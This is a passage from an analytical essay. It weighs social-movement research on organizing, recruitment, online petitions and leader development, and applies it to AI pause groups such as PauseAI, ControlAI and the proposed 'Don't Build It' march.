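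Shepherd, Roskill and colleagues (2025) had a better basis for comparison. They analyzed more than 80,000 notes that organizers wrote during campaigns at almost 120 Walmart stores between 2010 and 2015. From the notes, they measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much organizers used the connections between workers in a store to decide whom to spend time on. This approach is close to McAlevey's advice to look for the worker whom others follow. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top was associated with more than twice as many signed cards.

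Few campaigns could move from one end of that scale to the other, so paying more attention to workers' networks would usually have a smaller effect. The result is also a correlation and may not be causal. In a store where workers talk freely to organizers, the organizers will learn who is friends with whom and also collect more cards. But the study covers many campaigns with varying success, which makes it more informative than a history of one victory.

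This is difficult to apply to a pause campaign. An organizer at Walmart can learn over several weeks that the woman at the returns desk eats lunch with many of her coworkers. PauseAI's supporters in a city may be connected only by an email list, in which case there is no network to map until the group introduces them to each other.

### Giving people someone to recruit

Developing a leader includes giving somebody the job of recruiting others. Page and Ruebeck (2023), in *Reaching across the aisle*, tested a very small version of that job in online experiments with 25,000 Americans. In one, they invited nearly 9,000 Democrats who believed in human-caused climate change to email Congress about it. They told some that, if they sent an email, up to ten later participants would see an invitation from them to do the same. This raised the share who emailed by 16 percentage points, a relative increase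 of about half.

Much of that increase may have come from the pleasure of being seen to do the right thing. To check, Page and Ruebeck told another group that up to ten people would hear about their email, but only after those people had made their own decision. Participation was just 3 points higher among people who had a chance to influence somebody than in this group. People seem to want to get others to participate, but only modestly when those others are strangers.

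Liberals who saw an invitation were 5.8 percentage points more likely to email Congress, and conservatives were 2.1 points more likely. Even if ten liberals saw a person's invitation, it would add only about 0.6 of an email on average, so a chain of such invitations would die out. Friends who ask in person can presumably do better than a semi-anonymous note in a survey, and the case for training recruiters depends on how much better.

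Page and Ruebeck note that most earlier experiments on political participation studied voting, and few studied what citizens do between elections. This is one reason the evidence on leadership is still thin. Voting is a single act that public records confirm, whereas finding out whether a coached volunteer has coached anybody else takes much longer.

### Studying only winners

In *Prisms of the People* (2021), Han, McKenna and Oyakawa asked how organizations turn participation into political power. According to Futch's *Book Review*, they studied six organizations in Arizona, Kentucky, Minnesota, Nevada, Ohio and Virginia. One was a coalition that kept up a protest in Phoenix for 104 days in 2010, and another helped restore voting rights to people in Virginia who had been in prison. Han and her co-authors argue that the successful groups all had a committed constituency that was independent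 of other people's money and flexible enough to change course with its leaders.

The researchers chose these groups because the groups had succeeded. McKenna (2021) explained in webinar slides that they had looked for wins by organizations with few resources and a lot of power. This method is a problem because losing groups might have had the same qualities. If sixty organizations had built such constituencies and only six had won, researchers studying only the six would have reached the same conclusion.

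The defense is that victories by poor organizations are rare. According to McKenna's slides, one should normally expect the status quo to survive, so a random sample of such groups might contain no winners. Anyone studying how an improbable outcome happens has to look at cases where it did, and Han and colleagues say openly that they studied outliers. This is a reasonable way to find out what might work, and the book gives campaigners plausible things to try, but they can't use it to estimate their chances of success.

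The same objection applies to McAlevey's victories. It is much weaker against Han's chapters, because half of them were inactive, and against the Walmart study. McAdam also compared people who went with people who stayed at home.

### Keen members

A different selection problem arises inside the groups. An organization that asks a lot of its members tends to attract people who like doing a lot, and it may credit its training for enthusiasm they already had. For example, the Obama volunteers who gave ten hours a week might have given eight to any campaign that let them.

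Han's experiments avoid this problem, but only for the effects of messages, which she assigned at random. McAdam reduced it by comparing applicants only with other applicants. Han's matched chapters attracted similar kinds of people, but two doctors with the same job and income can differ a good deal in how much they enjoy meetings, which is hard to match.

Han's most striking reply is Munson's study of anti-abortion activists, nearly half of whom joined without being against abortion. Enthusiasm for the cause can't have brought those people in. But they may have been unusually sociable, and Munson studied activists who had reached the front lines, so he would have missed people who joined for company, disliked the politics and left. His study shows that groups can change some people's minds, which is useful for a pause group to know, but it doesn't show how likely a typical recruit is to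 change theirs.

A pause group could answer this question better than any of this research does. PauseAI US recruits volunteers to run local groups, and it could randomly choose which groups receive intensive coaching this year and which receive it next year. After twelve months, it could count how many people in each group had organized something or recruited somebody who did. The test would need more than a handful of groups because they vary so much, and some coached leaders would inevitably share what they learned with the others. But it would cost little, and no group would go without coaching for long.

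### Participation and policy

Nearly all these researchers measured activity, such as signatures, attendance or signed cards, which a group can increase without changing any policy. McKenna's slides include figures from a 2009 study of American lobbying by Frank Baumgartner and others on how often the side with more of a particular resource got its way. The side with more high-level allies in government won on 78 percent of issues. The side with more members won on only 50 percent, and the side that made larger campaign contributions did no better.

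Membership figures include people who have forgotten that they joined, while Han's argument is about members who would turn up at a legislator's office. The figures are therefore weaker evidence than they first seem for favoring ControlAI, which goes directly to legislators, over Irreplaceable, which is trying to build a base. Magee reviewed experiments on lobbying by ordinary citizens and concluded that it works and that small numbers of people can make a big difference. If so, a few hundred well-prepared constituents may influence legislators more than a very long membership list. The figures also don't show why politicians become allies, and some may do so because they fear an organized constituency.

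In *Beyond Numbers* (2021), Han, McKenna and Oyakawa looked for power in several places besides elections and legislation. They asked whether a group had a seat where decisions were made, whether it had changed the terms of the debate, and whether it had affected the stories people use to make sense of an issue. They told Good Authority that they avoided counting laws because a law can pass through a lucky combination of circumstances, as they thought had happened with voting rights in Virginia, and opponents can then weaken or reverse it. They wanted to know whether a group had won the right to go on influencing how officials carried out the policy.

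This standard suits a pause, which would need defending for years, but a campaign can meet it more easily than it can pass a law, and can more easily exaggerate its success. Almost any campaign can cite a meeting with an official or a phrase that journalists have picked up. Participation can at least be counted. In *Leadership, Membership, and Voice*, Andrews, Ganz and colleagues (2010) surveyed local Sierra Club groups and treated public recognition, member engagement and the development of leaders as separate outcomes. A pause group might do well at gaining public recognition but badly at engaging members and developing leaders, and its press coverage would not reveal the difference.

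## What AI pause groups ask their supporters to do

A supporter of an AI pause group can spend a minute emailing a politician or ten hours a week running a local branch. The groups tend to describe both as grassroots work. By Han's definitions, the person who sends the email has only responded to mobilizing, while the person who runs the branch may be learning to lead, depending on who makes the branch's decisions and whether anyone trains that person. The table sorts the main requests by how much effort they take and by three things that, in Han's account, organizers offer people and mobilizers mostly don't.

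| Request | Cost | Meets other supporters? | Gets coaching? | Has a say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email a politician through an online tool (PauseAI, ControlAI) | About a minute | No | No | No |
| Sign a statement or petition (Future of Life Institute, Irreplaceable) | About a minute | No | No | No |
| Pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people do | Half a minute now, perhaps a long trip later | Only if the march happens | No | No |
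| Endorse a warning about AI and recruit others (Firebell, a proposed group) | Anything from one conversation to a daily task | In an online forum | Written guides and help from other members | A vote on the guides |
| Phone California legislators and join a local squad | Minutes for the call, more for the squad | In the squad | Unclear | Members bring their own ideas |
| Attend a PauseCon, PauseAI's training conference | Two or three days and the journey | Yes | Yes | Attendees discuss strategy |
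| Take on a role in a PauseAI local group | Whatever hours the volunteer chooses | Yes | One-on-one meetings with the organizer | Depends on the group |
| Lead a local group for PauseAI US | Five to ten hours a week | Yes | Workshops for summer interns, unclear for others | Probably, over local events |
| Start a local group for PauseAI Germany | A first event, then regular meetings | Yes | An experienced volunteer travels to help | Yes |
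| Bring a union or club into the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition | Persuading fellow members | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

### Emails, calls and signatures

PauseAI's emailing tool, Activoice, lets people send a personalized message to a politician in under a minute. Each national group chooses which politicians to target. Matilda da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026) that the group had no way of tracking participation before its first Activoice campaign. In France, supporters used the tool to send an estimated 1,000 or more emails during a campaign about AI and jobs. Twelve national groups took part in an earlier campaign, timed for an AI summit in India, which produced thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. The number of participants was probably smaller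 than the number of emails, since one person can write to several representatives.

Activoice works much like the letter-writing template that Han contrasts with organizing. Da Rui and Fournes defend mass emails by arguing that representatives care less about how well a message reads than about how many constituents write and how engaged they seem. They describe constituents who take time "to identify whom they should write to and to think about what to say", but Activoice does most of that for its users. If a representative's staff know that an email took a minute, they learn less from it about whether the sender will remember AI at the next election. Wiblin also wants people to contact their representatives, but stresses personal contact that takes effort and suggests visiting them as well as writing.

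ControlAI offers templates for writing to representatives and guides to talking to other people about the risks. It is unclear how many people use them.

*We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026) asks Californians to call their state legislators in support of proposals that reached the governor's office in November. The proposals include a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The target is 50 calls by 1 December 2026 and 23,552 by 1 May 2027. The larger number comes from applying a model of messaging campaigns to a state of about 40 million people, but nobody knows enough about what persuades a legislature to justify such an exact figure. The plan also asks callers to first find a local squad, where people who like hosting potlucks or giving talks can work out together how to get others to call.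 This part is more promising because squads that last could develop leaders, which the calls won't do.

Requests for signatures have drawn the most people. More than 125,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence by 21 November 2025, about a month after its publication, according to Collective Action for Existential Safety, a group that lists ways to help prevent extinction. Irreplaceable uses petitions partly to find supporters. Its *Does This AI Researcher’s Warning Worry You?* quotes an Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone and asks readers whether the warning makes them more worried. People who answer may receive updates from the group. On 22 September 2026 the petition had 122 signers and a goal of 5,000, but the ten latest had signed within eight minutes of each other, so the group had probably only just started circulating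 it.

An email address helps an organizer only if they use it. The supporter who gave it has not yet met anyone in the group, and nobody's plans depend on her.

### A march that depends on 100,000 pledges

The "Don't Build It" march asks for a bigger commitment, but only on a condition. Supporters enter an email address and pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence if 100,000 people make the pledge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, would run the march, which takes its message from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to the campaign's *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the organizers would set a date once the pledge total is reached, with at least a month's notice unless an emergency had caused the surge in pledges. If the total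 falls short, they will turn to other strategies.

Many people would join a large march but not a small one, and if they all wait to see who else is going, none of them will go. A conditional pledge should let them commit early without the risk of standing almost alone outside the Capitol.

The page's designer, who posts as Raemon, explained his reasons in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* (2026), speaking for himself and not for MIRI. He thinks 100,000 marchers would show politicians that worrying about extinction is not fringe. He would rather not build up to that number through smaller marches. He argues that even a march of 10,000 would require recruiting well beyond people who work on AI safety, so it would take about as much work as one of 100,000. He also doesn't want to ask famous people for favors twice.

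Some commenters on Raemon's post disagreed. One pointed to the Moscow protests of 2011, where a large first rally showed people that it was safe to come to the next. Raemon replied that even the first rally drew at least 50,000 people. Another commenter objected that nobody can promise to be free on an unknown date with a month's warning. Raemon expected most people who pledged to mean only that they would try to come, in which case 100,000 pledges would produce a smaller march.

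When Raemon wrote, around February 2026, the pledge counter stood at 711. He wanted it to pass 1,000 because he thought visitors would then start to believe that the march might happen. By the end of May it had reached 1,056, and another 1,896 people had asked for updates. The 1,056 pledges are about 1 percent of what the march needs. They are also less than 1 percent of the number of people who signed the superintelligence statement, though the pledge had much less publicity, and its page includes a claim of certain extinction that some sympathizers reject.

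Raemon argues that people would find it easier to agree to a single protest than to a series. He says he would happily attend one but feels exhausted at the thought of several. He may well be right about recruitment, but Han's organizers keep going back to people and ask for a little more each time, because that is how people learn to lead. Someone who has pledged meets nobody and learns nothing while the number of pledges grows. If pledges did reach 100,000, MIRI could have as little as a month to find stewards who knew how to look after a crowd. Raemon points out, though, that conditional pledges are easy to collect, so the pledge page needn't take much effort away from slower organizing work.

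### Firebell

In *Memo*, Katja Grace (2026), who has surveyed AI researchers about the risks of their work, proposes a membership group called Firebell whose main activity would be recruiting. People would join by endorsing a statement, not yet written, that AI is a dire threat to humanity and an emergency. They would then "make noise" and bring in more members. They could raise the subject at Thanksgiving, write to friends, or ring bells, either at eight every evening or outside an AI lab when it took a dangerous step. Members could also talk on a private forum, write guides to these activities, and vote on them. In late November, Grace was still asking readers whether they would join.

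Firebell is harder to classify than an email tool. A member who persuades three friends to ring bells with her has taken responsibility for getting others to act, and if she helps them recruit friends of their own, she is organizing. But she could instead collect three endorsements and never speak to those people again. Grace is considering a leaderboard of who has brought in the most members, which would reward both kinds of recruiting equally. The same records could show which recruits went on to recruit others. That would be useful to know, because Page and Ruebeck found that invitations from strangers have only a small effect, and Firebell would depend on invitations from friends working much better.

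### Reasons for asking little

ControlAI's choice to make small requests of its supporters makes sense given how it gets results. In a pilot campaign, its staff wrote to British legislators who had not heard from them before and talked to 70, of whom 31 agreed to oppose superintelligence publicly. Legislators who agree to talk are probably more sympathetic than those who don't. Still, if nearly half of them agree after a good briefing, ControlAI has reason to spend its money on briefings and ask the public only for messages showing that constituents care. Spending a year training local leaders would be a slower way to get the same commitments.

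PauseAI's experience suggests that endorsements are easier to get from legislators than action. Da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position in February 2026 but asked for more public support. This is compatible with ControlAI's success, because signing a statement is much easier for a legislator than fighting an industry whose investment her own government is seeking. If Bricmont is typical, ControlAI will need an organized public when it asks legislators for more than a signature.

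A statement can attract a wider range of supporters because it asks only for their names. Susan Rice and Prince Harry both signed the Future of Life Institute's statement, but it seems unlikely that either would hand out flyers for a local group. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* was endorsed by both the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the American union federation) and the Congress of Christian Leaders. At least one of them would probably have declined if asked to provide volunteers.

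Speaking up in large numbers doesn't require anyone to become a leader, and it may affect people who are worried but say nothing. Da Rui and Fournes want more organizing, but they also hope for a "preference cascade", in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. Wiblin asks people to post about AI for a similar reason. He believes that someone is paying for automated accounts that make opposition to regulation look popular, and that too few professionals work on AI risk to correct that impression alone.

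Reaching a wide audience costs money. When someone compared signature counts, Fournes replied that PauseAI's total was lower because it had reached fewer people, not because it had a poor reputation, since the Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in about three years. A group with so little money cannot pay to reach a wide audience, so it has a practical reason to develop volunteers who will recruit others.

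### Training people who train others

Da Rui and Fournes call their approach recursive organising, which they define as "organisers who train the next organisers". They cite Han's 2014 book and the civil rights organizer Ella Baker. Leaders of national and local groups are supposed to train members to share the work and prepare the most capable to become leaders too. PauseAI supports this with training, mentoring by experienced organizers, toolkits and small grants, and tries to give volunteers full responsibility for clearly limited tasks. Da Rui and Fournes also cite McAdam's study of Freedom Summer as a reason for volunteers to recruit people who already trust them.

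This is very close to Ganz's teams, and PauseAI's instructions to its local organizers largely fit the same model. PauseAI advises them to meet each new volunteer alone, ask why they joined and what they enjoy, and then offer them a specific role, such as speaking at other groups' meetings, planning events, or arranging visits to congressional offices. At team meetings, each person says what they have done and what they will do next. PauseAI also recommends potlucks and game nights, much like the social events at Han's active chapters, because a group is more effective when its volunteers know each other.

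The sample targets in the same guide are less encouraging. PauseAI suggests that organizers set numerical targets, such as a team of 10 volunteers, 50 letters to Congress and three articles in local papers. None of the suggested targets is for the number of people who have learned to run something. An organizer in a hurry could meet the article target fastest by writing all three herself, acting as a lone wolf even though she has a team.

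PauseAI Germany has a more concrete procedure for starting local groups. One of its volunteers offers to lead a group, or it finds a possible leader through AI safety groups or effective altruism groups, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. A volunteer who works full time on local groups plans a first event with people in the city, travels there, and helps them hand out flyers and advertise online. After the event, the new group joins a monthly call with the others, and the national group tracks its progress. Local groups can ask the national group for topics and activities, but they often try their own ideas, and PauseAI Germany repeats the ones that work.

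This is organizing by Han's definition, since local people run the event with help, can decide what to do next, and hear from a more experienced person afterwards. The procedure depends heavily on the volunteer who travels, at least until the people she has helped can do the same in the next city. It also draws some of its recruits from groups whose members have usually already heard the case for AI risk. McAlevey would have wanted to know whether anyone outside those groups listens to their members.

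PauseAI US expects its local leaders to meet legislators or their staff in their home districts, run public events, build relationships with other activists and journalists, and support national campaigns. It advertises for people who know about AI governance, and welcomes anyone from undergraduates with a few months of campus organizing to advocates with decades of experience. Summer interns have similar duties and regular workshops to learn them, but the advertisement for leaders is mostly aimed at people who can already do part of the job. Newcomers get useful practice from a district meeting if they help prepare for it and then speak, but if the leader does all the talking, they only add to the turnout.

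### PauseCon and what came of it

PauseAI's most intensive training is PauseCon. At the first, in London in June 2025, about 60 volunteers trained in organizing and public speaking, handed out flyers, held a protest and discussed strategy. The second, in Brussels in February 2026, drew about 80 people from 15 countries for two days of workshops, followed by a public conference in the European Parliament.

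Da Rui and Fournes report that within weeks of the Brussels conference, attendees founded PauseAI Belgium, launched the year's largest AI safety events in Czechia, and started a project in which volunteer lawyers look into suing governments for negligence over AI risk. PauseAI Germany also gained another full-time organizer. The earlier London event led German volunteers to collect signatures from about 150 professors, and it inspired another volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, to initiate and pay for the Brussels conference.

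These are the best signs that any pause group is developing leaders, because they concern what people did after training. Coeurnelle's case fits the recursive idea literally, since one trainee made it possible to train eighty more. But the list includes only successes and doesn't show how many of the eighty were responsible for them. People who will cross Europe for a weekend of workshops are also unusually committed, and the founders of PauseAI Belgium might have started it without the training. Asking all eighty what they were running a year later would give a much better idea of what the training achieved.

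### Recruiting through unions and other groups

Most of these methods start with people who come forward because they worry about AI, but the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition starts with organizations. An experienced organizer for other causes founded it in 2026. Its members are an effective altruism group at Carnegie Mellon University, the Pitt Democrats, and two unions with about 1,000 members each. It wants safer AI and, more specifically, a bilateral treaty.

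This effort is closer to McAlevey's than anything else the pause campaigns have done. A union has a full membership list and its own organic leaders, and many of its members have never thought about superintelligence. The coalition could run a structure test in one union to see what share of the 1,000 its leaders reached. Until it runs such a test, nobody can tell whether it has 2,000 potential participants or only the goodwill of two union committees. The same doubt applies to the national unions that endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

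PauseAI also approaches other groups, but in its sample letter to a climate organization, it asks only that the organization share a link with its volunteers. Volunteers who follow the link come to PauseAI as strangers, without their leaders, whereas a union that joins a coalition can bring its leaders along.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that people worried about extinction sounded the alarm before they had built a coalition broad enough to channel the public's anger into politics. PauseAI has begun to attract people with other concerns. In February 2026 it organized a march in London with a group concerned about present harms, and da Rui and Fournes say that at the assembly afterward, people who had come because of those harms ended up supporting a pause. In a comment on their article, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those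 who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints they have about AI.

That answers McAlevey's question about people who don't yet agree better than one might expect from a group with such a specific demand. However, PauseAI Australia works to keep its message to politicians focused on extinction, so half of its recruits may have little say over the issue they joined to influence. It would be useful to know whether they stay as long as the others.

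### How many participants have become leaders

No pause group appears to have published how many people began by signing or attending something and now lead others. PauseAI reports more than fifteen national groups, and its French branch started ten local ones between December 2025 and about June 2026. If each group has its own leader, there are at least 25 leaders, not counting those of local groups in other countries.

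Obama's 2012 campaign had about one leader for every 73 volunteers. PauseAI describes its community as thousands of supporters and volunteers. If that means 3,000, it would need about 41 leaders to match that ratio, and it could easily have that many. The comparison favors the Obama campaign, because PauseAI's total includes supporters who have never volunteered and Obama's doesn't. On this rough evidence, PauseAI is small, but it isn't obviously short of leaders for its size.

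It is unclear whether PauseAI can replace the volunteers who lead its groups. Da Rui and Fournes admit that some early groups ended when one or two main volunteers got busy or moved away. Those volunteers had not trained anyone who could take over. PauseAI Germany now tries to make sure that a group will survive the loss of its leader.

About 200 people apply to volunteer with PauseAI every month, faster than the organization as a whole can take them in. Some applicants may never have the one-on-one meeting that its guide recommends. Da Rui and Fournes blame a lack of money, but they were raising funds when they wrote, which gave them a motive to stress the shortage and to present PauseAI's record favorably. They acknowledge that the public successes of early 2026 can't show that PauseAI's new training and management systems work, because local and national groups had planned most of those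 successes before the systems were in place. Outside checks are scarce, and Gates notes that most of the summaries in a November 2026 survey of grassroots groups came from the groups themselves and that nobody had independently verified their claims.

In one of PauseAI UK's scenarios for success, 20 of its volunteers in every constituency turn up to meet their member of parliament. That would take 13,000 people across the 650 constituencies, and someone in each constituency would have to bring the 20 together. The group has built an online platform where volunteers can join or lead projects and log their progress. Those records could show how many people who joined a project last year are running one now.

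## Why movements grow fast online, and what low-cost participation is worth

PauseAI UK would need about 13,000 volunteers for its constituency visits, while an online petition can collect that many names in an hour. In March 2019, a petition for the British government to cancel Brexit passed a million signatures about a day after it began to spread widely. It ended with more than six million, but Britain still left the European Union. Researchers can explain fairly well why such campaigns grow so quickly, but they disagree about what the signatures are worth.

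### How growth speeds up

In *Digitally Enabled Social Change* (2011), the sociologists Jennifer Earl and Katrina Kimport argue that movements grow fast online because the web makes protests much easier to start or join and lets people act together without being in the same place. Jubilee 2000 took more than two years to collect its signatures. Today one person can write an online petition in an evening, and the ten-thousandth signature takes her no more work than the tenth.

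Earl and Kimport think this has two effects. Established groups can do what they always did on a larger scale. But when campaigning becomes easy enough, people can also do it without any organization. These campaigns can stop after a few weeks without having failed, because they have no office or staff to maintain. Earl has compared them to flash floods, whose force comes from arriving all at once.

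Growth becomes sudden because people can see others joining. A signer shares the link, some of her friends sign, and some of them share it too. As with Ganz's teams, the total multiplies only while each signer brings in more than one other person on average.

Some people also wait to see how many others have acted. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a change in one person can determine whether the rest of a crowd acts. In his example, the first person in a crowd of 100 will act alone, the second will act once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so everyone ends up acting. If the second person instead needs to see two people act, the first person acts and nobody follows. A pollster could hardly tell these two crowds apart, which is one reason nobody can predict from opinion surveys when a movement will take off.

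In a 2011 experiment, the political scientist Helen Margetts and colleagues told people how many others had already signed a petition. This had the strongest effect when the number was above a million. A counter at 1,000 pledges may therefore not persuade many visitors, although Raemon hoped that passing that number would make the march on Washington look possible.

Most petitions never get near such numbers. Margetts, Taha Yasseri and Scott Hale tracked about 20,000 petitions to the British government over 18 months. More than 99 percent failed to reach the 10,000 signatures needed for an official response, and only 0.1 percent reached the 100,000 needed for a debate in Parliament. People who think of online movements as fast-growing are mostly remembering these rare successes. Whether a petition would succeed was practically decided within 24 hours, because signers quickly stopped bringing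 in others.

### Connective action

*The Logic of Connective Action* (Bennett and Segerberg, 2012) explains how large protests can form without members. In ordinary collective action, people join an organization and adopt its account of the problem. In connective action, they share a photograph or a story about why the issue matters to them, and the message spreads and people come together largely through this sharing. It works best with a theme that people can easily adapt to their own experience, such as Occupy's "We are the 99 percent".

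Bennett and Segerberg's "The Logic of Connective Action" distinguishes three types of large-scale action. In the first, traditional collective action, organizations coordinate their members and use social media mainly to publicize what they have decided. In the second, organizations provide the event and the online tools but stay in the background and let people give their own reasons for coming. For example, Put People First, a coalition that marched in London before the 2009 G20 summit, invited visitors to its website to write their own messages to world leaders. In the third, no organization is in charge, as with Occupy and Spain's *indignados*, who filled city squares in 2011 to protest against austerity and the political parties.

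None of the main AI pause groups fits this third type. ControlAI's lobbying is closest to the first and Irreplaceable's walkout is closest to the second, so the fact that the pause campaigns also recruit online is not enough reason to assume they share Occupy's problems. Their central demand is also hard to personalize, because few people have a personal story about a treaty. A nurse can easily name what she wants a say in, so Irreplaceable's broader demands should spread further, but they should also attract people who have not agreed on what they would settle for.

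Easy coordination also has a hidden drawback, according to Tufekci, because people don't build the trust and skill in deciding together (her "network internalities") that slower work would have given them.

### Evidence from Russia

Protesters use social media, but that doesn't show that social media causes protest. Cities where many people use a social network may also have more students or more angry people. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) got around this problem by using the history of VK, Russia's dominant social network.

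Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited students through a university forum and approved each account himself. Their friends and relatives at home then joined, which gave cities that had sent more students to the university in Durov's years a head start in VK use that was still visible in 2011. Cities that had sent more students a few years earlier or later had no such head start. The years in which a city's students attended were largely a matter of chance, so the researchers could treat this part of the difference in VK use almost as if they had assigned it at random.

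In December 2011, fraud in Russia's parliamentary elections set off protests across the country. Enikolopov and colleagues studied 625 cities on the first weekend of protests and estimated that 10 percent more users of the social network VK raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. As a check, they tested whether VK use in 2011 predicted protests from before VK existed, and it did not.

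*Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (2023) corrects a mistake in the original paper, which used wrong coordinates for 58 cities when calculating their distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg, used as controls. With the right coordinates, the two distances were so similar that the original calculation no longer gave a usable estimate. The preferred solution, using driving distances, gave an increase of about 4.3 percentage points in the probability of a protest and about 18 percent in the number of protesters.

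They chose this solution after seeing the problem, but controlling for only one of the original distances also gives results close to the first ones. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Plausible values range from about 2 to 12 percentage points for the probability of a protest, and from about 1 to 50 percent for the number of protesters.

Even a large percentage increase involved few people. In cities that had protests, only 0.4 percent of the population took part. By the original estimate, 1,000 more VK users meant about 50 more protesters.

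VK seems to have increased protest by helping people coordinate rather than by turning them against the government. The governing party did no worse in cities with more VK users, and may have done better. Among larger cities, those whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, although people discussed the fraud on both networks. Reading about the fraud was evidently not enough, and it helped people to be on the same network as those they might march with.

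VK therefore mobilized people who were already angry, which is encouraging for pause groups, since most of their sympathizers do nothing. But the Russians had a fresh grievance and an obvious moment to act on it. VK also had no visible relation to protest in a city until about a quarter of the population used it. Most people in the countries where pause groups campaign are already on social media, so these groups can't expect a similar boost from its further spread. Their opponents also have the same tools. The study covers a single weekend, so it cannot show whether any of the extra protesters became leaders.

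### Why links spread more easily than commitments

One acquaintance is enough to pass on a link, but persuading someone to spend a Saturday at a protest usually takes more. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call the spread of a behavior a simple contagion when one contact can be enough, and a complex contagion when people need to see several others act first, as they might with a risky protest or an unproven technology.

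The difference matters because of how friendships are arranged. Most people's friends know one another, but a few ties, which Centola and Macy call long ties, connect distant circles. A shared link can spread from Leicester to Lisbon through one long tie. But if people join a protest only after two friends have joined, someone in Lisbon whose only participating friend is in Leicester will stay at home. For the protest to spread there, several people in one circle must know several people in the other, which Centola calls a wide bridge.

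He tested the idea in an experiment published in 2010. About 1,500 volunteers joined an online health community, and he gave each of them a set of anonymous "health buddies". In the clustered networks, a person's buddies were also connected to each other, while in the others the connections were random. When someone registered for a health forum, their buddies received a message about it. About 54 percent of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38 percent in the random ones. Hearing from several people made a difference even though they were all strangers and registering was easy.

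Centola told Undark, a science magazine, that weak ties spread information well, but that for complex behavior "we need more than awareness". He thinks commitment can spread online as well as offline. *Complex contagions* (2022) points out that wide bridges usually consist of strong ties between people who live near each other, but can also form on social media, where many people in one group may know many people in another. A chat server where the same thirty people talk every evening could probably reinforce commitment in this way, but a mailing list cannot, because its members never see each other.

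Newer research gives long ties a larger role. In Centola and Macy's basic model, someone who needs to see two friends act never acts after seeing only one. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018), by Dean Eckles and colleagues, published in final form in 2024, assumes that a few people occasionally do. A long tie can then carry the behavior to a new place, where it spreads among neighbors. In that case, a campaign would spread better by connecting people in distant circles than by introducing friends of friends. Allison Wan, Christoph Riedl and David Lazer reached a similar conclusion in 2024. In their simulations, random networks usually spread a behavior at least as far as clustered ones, even when seeing several others act made people much more likely to join.

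These newer results come from mathematical models, so they don't prove how protest actually spreads. They do fit the way PauseAI Germany builds each local group around one willing volunteer. A few such volunteers are enough to bring the movement to new places, but each group then needs members who persuade one another to keep coming.

### A million members for Darfur

Some of the best data on what people do after joining a cause online come from the Save Darfur "Cause", a Facebook group about the war in Darfur, in western Sudan. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) uses complete records of who joined the group, who recruited them and who gave money through it between May 2007 and January 2010. By the end of that period, the group's 1,174,612 members had given $90,776 through it.

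Among members who had joined early enough to have had time to do more, 72.19 percent never recruited anyone and 99.76 percent never donated. Participation also fell over time. The group had gained 64 percent of its members by the end of 2007, and those who joined later did less and less.

The donation figure is very low. Mail appeals typically get money from 2 to 8 percent of recipients, and the wider Save Darfur campaign raised more than $1 million by mail in fiscal year 2008. The comparison slightly favors mail, since charities choose whom to write to and many Facebook users in 2007 were students, but these two factors are very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

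More than a quarter of members recruited someone else, which is a lot for people who had only clicked a button. About 225,000 people joined on their own and the rest came through other members, so each member recruited 0.81 others on average. That rate is too low to keep a group growing forever, but it made this one five times larger than it would have been with only the people who joined on their own.

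A very small share of members drove most of that growth. Lewis and colleagues found that without the most influential 1 percent and everyone they had recruited, directly or indirectly, the membership would have been 63 percent smaller. These people were leaders in the sense that they got others to act, but there is no sign that anyone had trained them. The odds of donating were more than three times as high for members who joined on their own as for those who were recruited. Among recruits, the odds were about seven times as high if their recruiter had donated. This may be because generous people have generous friends, but it also fits the idea that people do more when someone they know has already done it.

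The researchers suggest that the group's size may have discouraged effort. Its page showed how many members it had, and someone who sees a million may assume that others will pay. The canvassers in the European party experiment did less for much the same reason. People can therefore be drawn to a group because it is large and then assume that nobody needs them to do more.

Lewis and colleagues' data cover only recruiting and giving through one application, which is too little to support their conclusion that Facebook "conjured an illusion of activism". A member who wrote to Congress or attended a rally would look inactive in these records, and the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed other contributions. The study does support the claim that low-cost participation does not by itself produce leaders, but it offers less support for the stronger claim that such participation is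 worthless.

### When small acts lead to larger ones

Signing a petition might make people less active if they feel they have done their part. But people who have signed may also agree to do more because they want to behave consistently. Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014) found that the outcome depends partly on whether others can see the first, token act of support. People later gave more help to a cause if that act had been private.

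Their explanation is that a public token, such as a pin on a coat, already makes a good impression on other people, while a private one makes supporters think about their own values and want to act on them. A seminar paper by Ben Messaoud reports average donations in the first experiment of $0.86 after private support, $0.34 after public support and $0.15 after no support. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so the public token brought no clear benefit, but there is also no evidence that it made people less willing to give.

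Public support can still lead to further support. Kristofferson and colleagues found that the effect depended on whether people felt connected to the cause and saw it as matching their values. *Slackers unite* (2013), the University of Chicago's announcement of the study, quotes their advice that charities make token support more private or remind supporters of the values they share with the cause.

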